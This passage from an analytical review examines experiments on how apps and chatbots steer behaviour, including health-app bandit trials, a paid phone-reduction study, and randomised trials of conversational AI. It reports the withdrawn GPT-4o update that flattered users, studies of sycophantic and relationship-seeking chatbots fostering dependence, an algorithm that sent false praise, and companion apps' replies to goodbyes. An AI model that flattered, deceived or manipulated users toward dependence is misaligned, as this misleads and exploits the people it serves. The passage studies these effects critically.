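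The stakes were also very low. Participants in the competition received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, so even someone who predicted every reward could have earned at most another 50 cents. Many people would not think hard about a choice worth one cent. With more money at stake, they might explore more and discover the hidden rewards, or they might become more attached to an option that seemed to work. The experiments cannot show which would happen.

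A more important limitation is that the two options were equally good. Swaying someone who is indifferent between two identical squares is much easier than overcoming a preference, such as getting her to watch clips when she would rather sleep. A harder version of the task could assign 20 rewards to the target and 30 to the other option, then increase the difference until the software could no longer produce a majority for the target. This would measure, in cents, how much people can be led to give up.

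Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that RaCaS may be less effective outside the laboratory. They also suggest that 69.8% is a lower bound on its potential, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily. A better version could probably exceed that figure in the same task, but it might not do as well in ordinary life, where friends, deadlines and other apps compete for people's attention.

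The main experiments also ended while the software was still assigning rewards. Under RaCaS, the preference for the target grew through most of the session, but the claim that it would persist without the algorithm remains untested. Another hundred trials, in which both options were rewarded at random with equal odds, would show how quickly the preference faded. Half the participants could also be told that the odds were now equal. If they went back to choosing both options equally while the others did not, then the preference had been a belief about the odds.

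## Field experiments on apps, feeds and games

In the laboratory experiments, software steered people's choices between two squares for a few minutes. Experiments on real products run for weeks or months and involve behaviour that matters more to people, such as exercising, taking medicine and using Facebook. Researchers have less control over these experiments because they cannot fix how rewarding a walk or an evening online will be.

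Several teams have tested the effect of personalisation in health apps by randomising people between messages chosen by a learning algorithm and some alternative. The algorithm is usually a contextual bandit, like the simpler recommenders described earlier, but it learns from steps walked or pills taken instead of clicks. People joined these trials to exercise more or to manage a disease, so an algorithm that gets them to walk more or take their pills is usually doing what they wanted. Steering people with a learning algorithm is therefore not exploitative in itself.

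### Messages chosen by a learning algorithm

In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (2017), Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues gave 27 sedentary people with type 2 diabetes a phone app that detected walks of ten minutes or more. For 26 weeks, seven of them received the same weekly reminder to exercise. Each day, the other 20 could receive a warning that they needed to exercise, praise for keeping to their own plan, praise for exercising more than other people, or nothing.

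For the first three months, a preset rule with a random element chose among these four options. After that, the algorithm chose. Each morning it used a person's age, sex, recent activity and recent messages to predict how each option would change their activity by the next day. It favoured the options with the best predictions but kept trying the others.

Activity rose over time under the algorithm, fell slightly among people who got the weekly reminder, and hardly changed under the preset rule. These results are encouraging, but the weekly group had only seven members and got far fewer messages. The algorithm also always came after the preset rule, so anything else that changed over those months could explain part of the difference. In the daily group, 80% said the messages had helped them exercise more often, while nobody in the weekly group did. Yet 67% of the weekly group said they had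 become more active since joining, compared with 56% of the daily group.

Some of the messages were untrue. The biggest increases in activity followed praise for exercising more than the average person in the user's group, but there were no groups. Users who had already met their goal could also be warned that they had not exercised enough. Yom-Tov and colleagues allowed this so that the algorithm could try every message in every situation. An algorithm that learns only from activity can come to favour a false message if it works better than the true ones, as the praise did here. Burr and colleagues would have to call this deception, even though it served the patients' own goal.

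In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach with 60 people whose diabetes was poorly controlled. Electronic pill bottles recorded when they took their medication. For six months, 29 of them received a daily text, and the algorithm learned which features to include, such as a positive framing, a mention of loved ones or a count of the days they had taken their pills.

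Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is about double the raw difference, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The 31 people in the comparison group received no messages, so any daily text might have worked as well. In an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 people who got texts responded about equally to every kind, so having an algorithm choose between texts could have made little difference for them.

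### Adaptive against random messages

A trial can isolate the effect of adaptation only if one group receives similar messages without it. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial that included such a group, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group got daily texts chosen by an algorithm, another got daily texts chosen at random from the same collection, and a third got only a weekly question about their mood. The researchers had planned for 276 people but analysed 168.

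A straight line fitted to the adaptive group's daily steps rose by 3.6 steps a day, or 606 over the whole trial, which was significantly faster than the lines for the other two groups. The result looks less impressive when each group's gain is added to its starting level.

| Messages | Estimated steps on day 1 | Estimated gain | Estimated steps on day 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
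| Random | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

By the end, the adaptive group was walking only 46 steps a day more than the random group. It had started about 500 steps behind. That gap was not statistically significant, but a group that starts low by chance will often rise towards the average anyway. The trial was too small to rule this out, though the algorithm may have caused the whole gain. Among the 105 people recruited online, the adaptive group's steps did not rise significantly faster than the others'.

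The algorithm also sent more messages, because the random group got the "no message" option far more often. The percentages that Aguilera and colleagues report work out to about 1.85 feedback and motivational messages a day for the adaptive group and about 1.56 for the random group. If more messages make people walk more, a rule that sent both kinds of message every day would have produced that benefit without using any information about the individual.

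*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which Google ran on its Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day to four groups. The control group received no extra messages. The other three got one message a day for 60 days, in the morning or the afternoon, on one of six themes (such as planning or the benefits of exercise). The random group got a random theme and time. For the fixed group, a survey at the start determined which themes came up most often. For the adaptive group, an algorithm chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time each day to increase the person's steps over the next 24 hours.

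This trial is especially useful because it had a fixed group, whose messages were tailored to each person's answers but never changed in response to what the person did. Comparing this group with the adaptive group separates the effect of continuing to adapt messages from the effect of tailoring them once.

| Comparison | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive against no messages | 296 | 210 |
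| Adaptive against random | 218 | 147 |
| Adaptive against fixed | 238 | 135 |
| Random against no messages | 78 | 63 |

In the first month, the adaptive group increased its steps significantly more than every other group. But Lee and colleagues had chosen the second month for their main analysis, and by then the adaptive group's leads over the random and fixed groups were no longer significant (p = 0.2 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its lead over the control group was still significant (p = 0.01). The abstract presents this as a prespecified primary result, but it is not among the four primary comparisons listed in the methods, all of which were null.

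The difference between adaptive and random messages in the second month was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +309 steps, so adaptation may still have had an effect. The best estimates suggest that adaptation produced most of the benefit, since random messages added only 63 steps and adaptive ones 210. In the laboratory, a schedule that ignored the individual produced most of the effect. The Fitbit estimates are too imprecise to establish the opposite for exercise, but they are a reason not to apply the laboratory proportion to other products.

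The trial's analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised, because it left out people who withdrew, turned out to be ineligible or wore the device too rarely. More people withdrew from the control group than from any other. If motivation differed between the groups among those who stayed, that could explain some of the differences in steps.

Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is small. An extra 210 steps is about 4% of what these users walked before the trial, and a tenth of a standard deviation. RaCaS, the most successful program in the laboratory competition, moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations. A person who is indifferent between two squares loses nothing by switching, but a walk takes time and effort, and a text message is a weak reward for it. Apps that offer something people enjoy immediately might steer them more strongly.

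### How much the software knew about each person

An algorithm can raise the average without learning much about individuals. In the Fitbit trial, the algorithm trained on pooled data from everyone in the adaptive group, and the features that most influenced its predictions were walking patterns before the trial, weight and age, all of which were fixed. Its choices also differed only modestly from random ones. It sent 10% more messages about the user's ability to exercise and 7% more in the later time slot. Sending everybody more of those messages might have captured some of the benefit, but no group received such a schedule. The random and fixed groups are fair comparisons, but neither received the best non-personalised schedule, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about personalisation.

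In an exit survey, 37% of the adaptive group rated the customisation and relevance of their messages favourably, compared with 27% of the random group and 25% of the fixed group. In the control group, 11% also gave favourable ratings, although they had received no messages.

HeartSteps, a series of trials of a walking app, shows in more detail what such an algorithm learns about one person. In the first trial, described in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the app decided at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to suggest a walk. The researchers then counted the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. This gives at least 210 small experiments per person. The design efficiently measures the effect of a single suggestion, but comparing suggestions chosen by a learning algorithm with those chosen without one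 takes a further step.

A later version used an algorithm to estimate the probability that a suggestion would help at a given moment, and sent one with that probability. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results from eight users, who took an average of 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision point than they had in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. But there was no control group, and people who have just joined a walking study may walk more anyway.

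The algorithm's records also contain apparent signs of personalisation, as if it had discovered something about individual users. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows graphs for two of the 91 users in the trial. Within days, the algorithm was predicting that suggestions would always help one of them. It predicted that suggestions would help the other at times of day when that user's walking had been steady, but not when it had been erratic.

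Ghosh and colleagues warn that such patterns can arise by chance. The algorithm sends suggestions partly at random and updates its predictions from noisy step counts, so a few of the 91 users' graphs will look striking even if there is nothing to learn. They propose simulating users who have no such differences, running the algorithm on them many times, and counting how often equally striking graphs appear. The real data would be evidence of personalisation only if they contained more of these graphs than the simulations did.

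The same caution applies to claims that people fall into distinct types. Yom-Tov and colleagues sorted 18 patients into three clusters by how they reacted to each message, and Lauffenburger and colleagues sorted 29 into three. Both used k-means clustering, which divides any set of people into as many groups as the analyst chooses, whether or not real groups exist.

### After the messages stop

The published effects in all four message trials were measured while participants were still receiving messages. Aguilera and colleagues call their final estimates "postintervention", but those estimates are for day 168, the last day of the programme. The trials therefore don't test the persistence claim. Someone who walked an extra 210 steps a day while the Fitbit app was sending them encouragement may have gone back to their old routine the week after it stopped.

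Designers of software that personalises rewards sometimes assume that its effects on users wear off. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a program that helps a person through something like physiotherapy, either by making them more patient or by making the exercises feel less unpleasant. In the model, the person's original patience or dislike returns by the next step. If real users are like this, the program can help them only while they keep using it, and a harmful program could do no lasting damage to what they want.

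### Paying people to use their phones less

An experiment that left the apps' software unchanged provides much better evidence on persistence. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed a program on their Android phones that recorded which app was on the screen. The researchers concentrated on six apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (counted as one). At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps.

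The experiment ran from March to July 2020, in periods of about three weeks. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn a bonus for using the six apps less during the third period, and they learned about it three weeks in advance. The bonus was $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. Independently of the bonus, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for limiting their own use.

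| Period | Situation of the bonus group | Effect on daily use of the six apps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Knows that the bonus is coming | −5 minutes |
| 3 | Earns money for using the apps less | −56 minutes |
| 4 | Bonus has ended | −19 minutes |
| 5 | Bonus ended three weeks earlier | −12 minutes |

The 56-minute reduction was 39% of the control group's use. People gave up this time for $2.50 an hour or less, so they can't have valued it much. After the payments stopped, about a third of the reduction remained for the next three weeks and about a fifth for the three weeks after that.

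The two groups were treated the same except for the information and reminders about the bonus, and nearly everyone who reached the start of the treatments stayed to the end. The later reductions are therefore good evidence that using the apps less for three weeks leads people to use them less afterwards. If using an app less weakens the tendency to use it, then using it more should strengthen that tendency, which software could exploit. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because nobody was paid to use the apps more.

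### From the bonus to an estimate of habit

Allcott and colleagues turn these numbers into an estimate of habit with a stock of past use, similar to the one in rational addiction theory. If x is use in one period, the stock s follows

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here ρ is the share that carries over to the next period. Each extra minute of stock then raises use by b minutes. The two unknowns, ρ and b, follow from the sizes of the three reductions. The effect in period 4 must equal bρ × 56, so bρ is 19/56, or 0.34. The effect in period 5 depends on what is left of both earlier reductions, which gives

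ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29

With unrounded data, the estimates are ρ = 0.30 and b = 1.15. With these values, the 56-minute reduction lowers the stock in period 4 by 0.30 × 56 = 17 minutes, which lowers use by 1.15 × 17 = 19 minutes. In period 5, the stock is lower by 0.30 × (17 + 19) = 11 minutes, which lowers use by about 12 minutes. Both reductions in use match what the researchers observed, but they had to, because two unknowns can always be fitted to two numbers. A third period without the bonus would have tested the formula.

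An extra hour a day on these apps for three weeks would lead to an extra 20 minutes a day over the next three weeks and about 13 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. Because the effect fades, it doesn't suggest that a few weeks of heavy use lock people into the habit.

"Habit" here means only that past use raises later use, which is much broader than the habit of the rat that keeps pressing a lever for cheese it no longer wants. Allcott and colleagues say this effect of past use could reflect automatic responses to cues, knowledge of the apps that people later forget, or connections with friends that weaken when neglected. The software may also contribute, since a recommender has less recent data after three weeks of low use. The lasting effect therefore supports the persistence claim for digital use in general, but does not show that users' tastes changed.

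The experiment does give evidence against the explanation that users are rational addicts. Rational addicts who know that using the apps will soon cost them money should start cutting down early, because a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the bonus. The model implies that fully forward-looking users would have reduced their use by 16 minutes a day while waiting. Actual use fell by 5 minutes a day over the whole waiting period and by only 2 in its second half, when rational addicts should have cut down the most.

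Participants predicted quite accurately in advance that the bonus would still lower their use after it ended. They understood the habit but didn't act on that knowledge when deciding whether to open the app.

### Limits that people set for themselves

The limit tool resembles the lock described earlier as a way to distinguish mistakes from preferences. Participants set a daily limit for each app, and changes took effect only the next day, so they couldn't raise a limit on the spot to keep scrolling. When time ran out, the app closed. Most users could get more time, but often only after waiting two to 20 minutes, and some couldn't get more at all.

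Nobody received money for setting limits, but 78% of the people with the tool still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. It reduced their use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who had come to prefer the extra use would have no reason to pay to prevent it, so for those who did pay, at least part of their normal use looks like a mistake by their own standard.

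Participants overrode the limits a good deal. Keeping to them strictly would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. Some overrides were probably due to temptation, and others may have been sensible exceptions, such as for a long call with a relative. About half of the time saved on the six apps went to other apps on the phone, where people had been less likely to set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps.

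Allcott and colleagues then estimate the strength of temptation in dollars. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so reducing it by a full hour would take a bonus of about 2.50/0.93 = $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced daily use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in the first period they were available. A bonus of 2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect. Temptation therefore makes people act as if each hour on the apps were worth $1.09 more than they would say in advance.

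Participants were aware of most of this temptation. In each survey, the control group predicted its use over the next three weeks, and the predictions were too low by an average of 6 minutes a day. By the same method, that error corresponds to $0.27 an hour, so participants underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

### The estimate of 31%

Temptation increases app use, which then forms a habit that increases later use. To find the combined long-run effect, Allcott and colleagues calculated how much people would use the six apps without temptation, habit or both.

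| | With habit | Without habit |
|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 153 minutes a day | 78 minutes a day |
| Without temptation | 105 minutes a day | 54 minutes a day |

The study's best-known result is that removing temptation alone lowers use by 48 minutes, or 31%. *Digital addiction*, a Brookings summary of a 2026 policy brief by the same researchers, says that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. That wording could mislead, because the original paper defines digital addiction as habit and self-control problems together, while the 31% is the effect of removing only the self-control problems. Removing both would lower use by about 99 minutes, or 65%. That larger figure would not measure harm either, because habit can include learning and friendships that people are glad to have.

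Unlike the 16% from the limits, the 31% also depends on the model's formula for habit. If the formula is right, people with limits should have found them easier to keep as their stock of past use shrank. From the estimates above, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes a day to about 41 by the fifth period, but it fell to 19 minutes by the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to money. The 16% is the safer figure because the extra 15 percentage points come from the predicted growth, which did not happen in the 12 weeks when the researchers could have seen it.

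Other features of the experiment affect its results in different directions. Participants had clicked on an advertisement and agreed to have their phone use recorded. The surveys guided them through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The experiment also took place in the first spring of the pandemic, which 88% of participants said had increased their phone use. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the tool removed temptation completely. If it didn't, the estimate of temptation is too low.

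### Facebook and web browsers

The bonus and the limits changed how much people used the apps, but not how the apps chose what to show, so the experiment could not measure how much of the habit or temptation comes from personalised rewards. The feed experiments on Kuaishou and on bedtime reminders had the opposite limitation, because they changed the ranking of videos but never removed the feed.

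The figures for individual apps offer a hint. The third column below shows how much time the limits people chose would have cut from their original use.

| App | Daily use at the start | Time the limits would have removed | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 69 minutes | 20 minutes | 29% |
| Web browsers | 44 minutes | 10 minutes | 23% |
| Instagram | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 25% |
| YouTube | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 35% |

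A browser mostly shows people what they ask for, yet participants chose to restrict it almost as much as they restricted Instagram. The bonus and limits also reduced browser use more than use of any other app except Facebook. If personalised feeds were the main source of self-control problems, we would expect a clearer gap between browsers and other apps. The comparison is rough, because people may limit their browser to keep themselves from opening Facebook and YouTube in it. But the result is consistent with the example of slot machines, which keep people playing without using any information about them.

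The changes participants said they wanted also differed by app. On average, they said they would ideally use Facebook 22% less. They also wanted to cut back on games, video streaming and messaging, but not on email, news or maps, and they wanted slightly more time with music and podcasts. A company that judged all these apps by time spent would miss the difference. This is what Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and deliberate sides would predict, although participants were reporting their wishes in a survey, not acting on them.

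When asked about their overall phone use, 42% of participants said it was about right, and nearly everyone else said it was too much. The estimated effect of temptation also varied widely. It was under 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

### Whether using the apps less made people better off

The results most relevant to the exploitation claim show whether people were better off by their own standards when they used the apps less. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones or using them for longer than intended, and said their actual use was closer to their ideal. But these reports came from people who knew they were in a study about reducing phone use.

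Effects on well-being were small. The bonus improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits improved it by 0.04, which was not significant. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the bonus's effect was also uncertain (p = 0.09). The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

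The monetary loss per person is also modest. Excess use costs the average participant about $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, according to a simple calculation from the temptation estimate. This is close to the $4.20 they would give up for the limit tool, although the two figures come from different measurements. Across 240 million American users, the daily loss adds up to $19.2 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate how the losses build up over time. After a year of lower use, people might feel calmer, or they might miss friends they had lost touch with.

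Deactivation experiments remove an app altogether. In 2020, Allcott and Gentzkow, with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, published one in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for four weeks. This reduced their use by an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same increase as the bonus produced. The later paper also lists this study among those in which a temporary change had lasting effects. But deactivation removes friends' news, groups and event invitations along with the ranked feed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of Facebook as a whole.

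The average of 0.09 probably combines a larger benefit for some people with little or none for others. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, some people started with a stronger wish to restrict their phone use, or with more signs of addiction. Both treatments improved these people's combined survey results two to three times as much as everyone else's.

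## Randomised trials of conversational AI

The feeds in the last section chose among posts and videos that other people had made, whereas a chatbot writes its own rewards in reply to what each user has just typed. These rewards may be praise, attention or companionship. For example, a user who mentions a quarrel with her sister can get sympathy about it within seconds.

Many chatbots also have a memory, usually a summary of earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's instructions. It holds facts about one person, such as a sister's name. Developers also train the model by rewarding the kinds of reply that people rate highly. This training pools the ratings of many users, so it changes the model for everyone at once. Neither the memory nor the training has to involve learning which replies bring a particular user back, so a conversation can feel very personal without being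 a test of the claim about personalised rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

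A hypothetical example shows how adding a signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 6. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight and the main signal 70%, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 5.1 to 4.6. If each has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 5.0 to 4.5.

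OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be the only cause.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, but none of them measured flattery. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy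 in GPT-4o* (2025).

Here, optimising for approval led to flattery in a real product, as it had with chatbots trained on simulated users. The case resembles clickbait more than a system that slowly builds up an appetite, because the flattering answers earned approval immediately. But OpenAI published no measurements of how those few days affected users, so the case does not test the five claims, which are about users.

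### Flattery and the wish to return

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it affirms what users think or do whether or not they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts describing conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

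Cheng and colleagues then had 800 adults discuss a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight exchanges. They instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the version that justified their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right, half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and 0.6 points more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

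These results support the steering claim only for judgements and intentions. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiments don't test whether the effects persist, and they measured the wish to return with a survey rather than by tracking actual visits. The replies fitted each person's story, but everyone in a group got the same degree of flattery.

The other version of the model was critical, so the difference in results combines the effect of flattery with the effect of disapproval. It is also unclear whether the flattery did harm, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

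*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one. A second pass removed any affirming language from the neutral model's answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that disapproval produced part of the effect they found.

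Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging model or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could be harmful in such cases.

Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker (on a seven-point scale) among users of the flattering model than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering model were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the trial's four main outcomes, including how humble people were about their own opinions, showed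 no significant difference.

The shift towards asking the AI appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like people finding out what the chatbot offers than a slow change in what they want. Measurements stopped when the conversations did, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the shift lasts after people stop using the chatbot. The software kept no memory between sessions, so it did not adapt from one to the next. Even so, participants felt slightly more understood by the flattering model as the weeks went on.

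In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles for three exchanges each and then chose one to continue with. The flattering model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trained a model on such choices would be training it to flatter, even if every user chose freely.

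### Liking and wanting over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers looked for signs that participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as in Berridge and Robinson's theory.

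The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations as it composed a reply. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the model warmer and more likely to talk about "itself" and express interest in the user, while a negative number made it colder and more formal. Each participant used the model at one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, for the whole month.

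After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, as a measure of liking. The main measure of wanting was how strongly they agreed, each Friday, that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares models with positive and negative settings, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average effect of seeking a relationship | What happened over the month |
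|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

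Liking and wanting diverged slightly on average. Ratings of how engaging the relationship-seeking models were fell by about 3 points over the month. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether, and anybody might be sadder about a final goodbye than about a weekend without it. Sadness at an ending also isn't quite the same as craving. A stronger test would measure whether people go out of their way to get another conversation.

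Kirk and colleagues included one such test, in which participants could leave at the end or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye. Relationship-seeking models did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones. The most popular setting was a moderately friendly +0.5, which also scored highest for liking and attachment. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to about +0.3.

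They also estimated a trend in liking and wanting for each participant. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The figure was one in 11 for a relationship-seeking model that discussed emotional topics, compared with an avoiding one that discussed politics. These numbers are easy to overinterpret because the main classification counted only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking qualified. Sadness rose in 68% of all participants, so a fall in liking was much of what distinguished the "dependency" group, and liking has further to fall when a model makes a very good first impression.

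The increased intention to seek AI companionship is the result closest to the changed-utility claim. In a separate study, one conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, so repetition may matter. But people in the four-week trial reported their intention on the last day, while they still had the chatbot, and nobody followed them up afterwards. Relationship-seeking models also made AI seem 11 points more conscious to them and raised their belief that it really is conscious by 5 points. Someone who comes to think that a chatbot might have feelings could reasonably expect more from its company without any change in preferences.

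### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

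Participants who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their starting scores. However, the trial did not randomise usage time, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked more because of it, and the starting scores would not have captured that. Most participants also talked for little longer than required. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, though one participant averaged almost 28.

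In the randomised comparisons, with time spent held constant, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, but these advantages disappeared among heavy users. The voices also changed how much time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a voice affects people mainly by keeping them talking, holding time constant removes part of the effect we want to measure. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics, which doesn't fit the simple idea that intimacy makes people dependent.

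Loneliness fell a little over the month across all groups, and so did socialising with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games, both for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or their relationships with family and friends. The chatbot users reported more desire to connect with other people over the first two weeks.

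*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, giving the number of participants as 183 and mentioning a follow-up four weeks later. By then the word games, which were not personalised, had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small and could have missed a modest difference in loneliness. But it is the only one here that followed up with people after a long run of conversations had ended, so it bears most directly on persistence.

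### Memory of earlier conversations

Kirk and colleagues also gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered previous conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without one. Memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their well-being. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (4.5 points). Even without a memory, relationship-seeking models seemed 13 points more personalised than the others, so people may mistake a chatbot's warmth for knowledge of them.

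In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalisation, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third neither. People's perceptions of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. The personalised versions led to some differences in how people shared information and responded to advice.

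The trial by Akbulut and colleagues lasted only five days and was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. It could therefore have missed effects as small as those of flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, which were about 0.2. Akbulut and colleagues also used a chatbot that was more restrained than a commercial one might be. In a pilot, the model had sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

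These two trials offer little support for the personalisation claim, but they tested a mild form of personalisation. The software adapted what it said to facts about the user. It did not test which kinds of praise or attention made that user return and then use more of them. Memory might also matter more when combined with flattery. OpenAI says that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

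### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell conversation with a simulated friend or partner. People sometimes say goodbye to these characters before closing the app, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11.5% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records.

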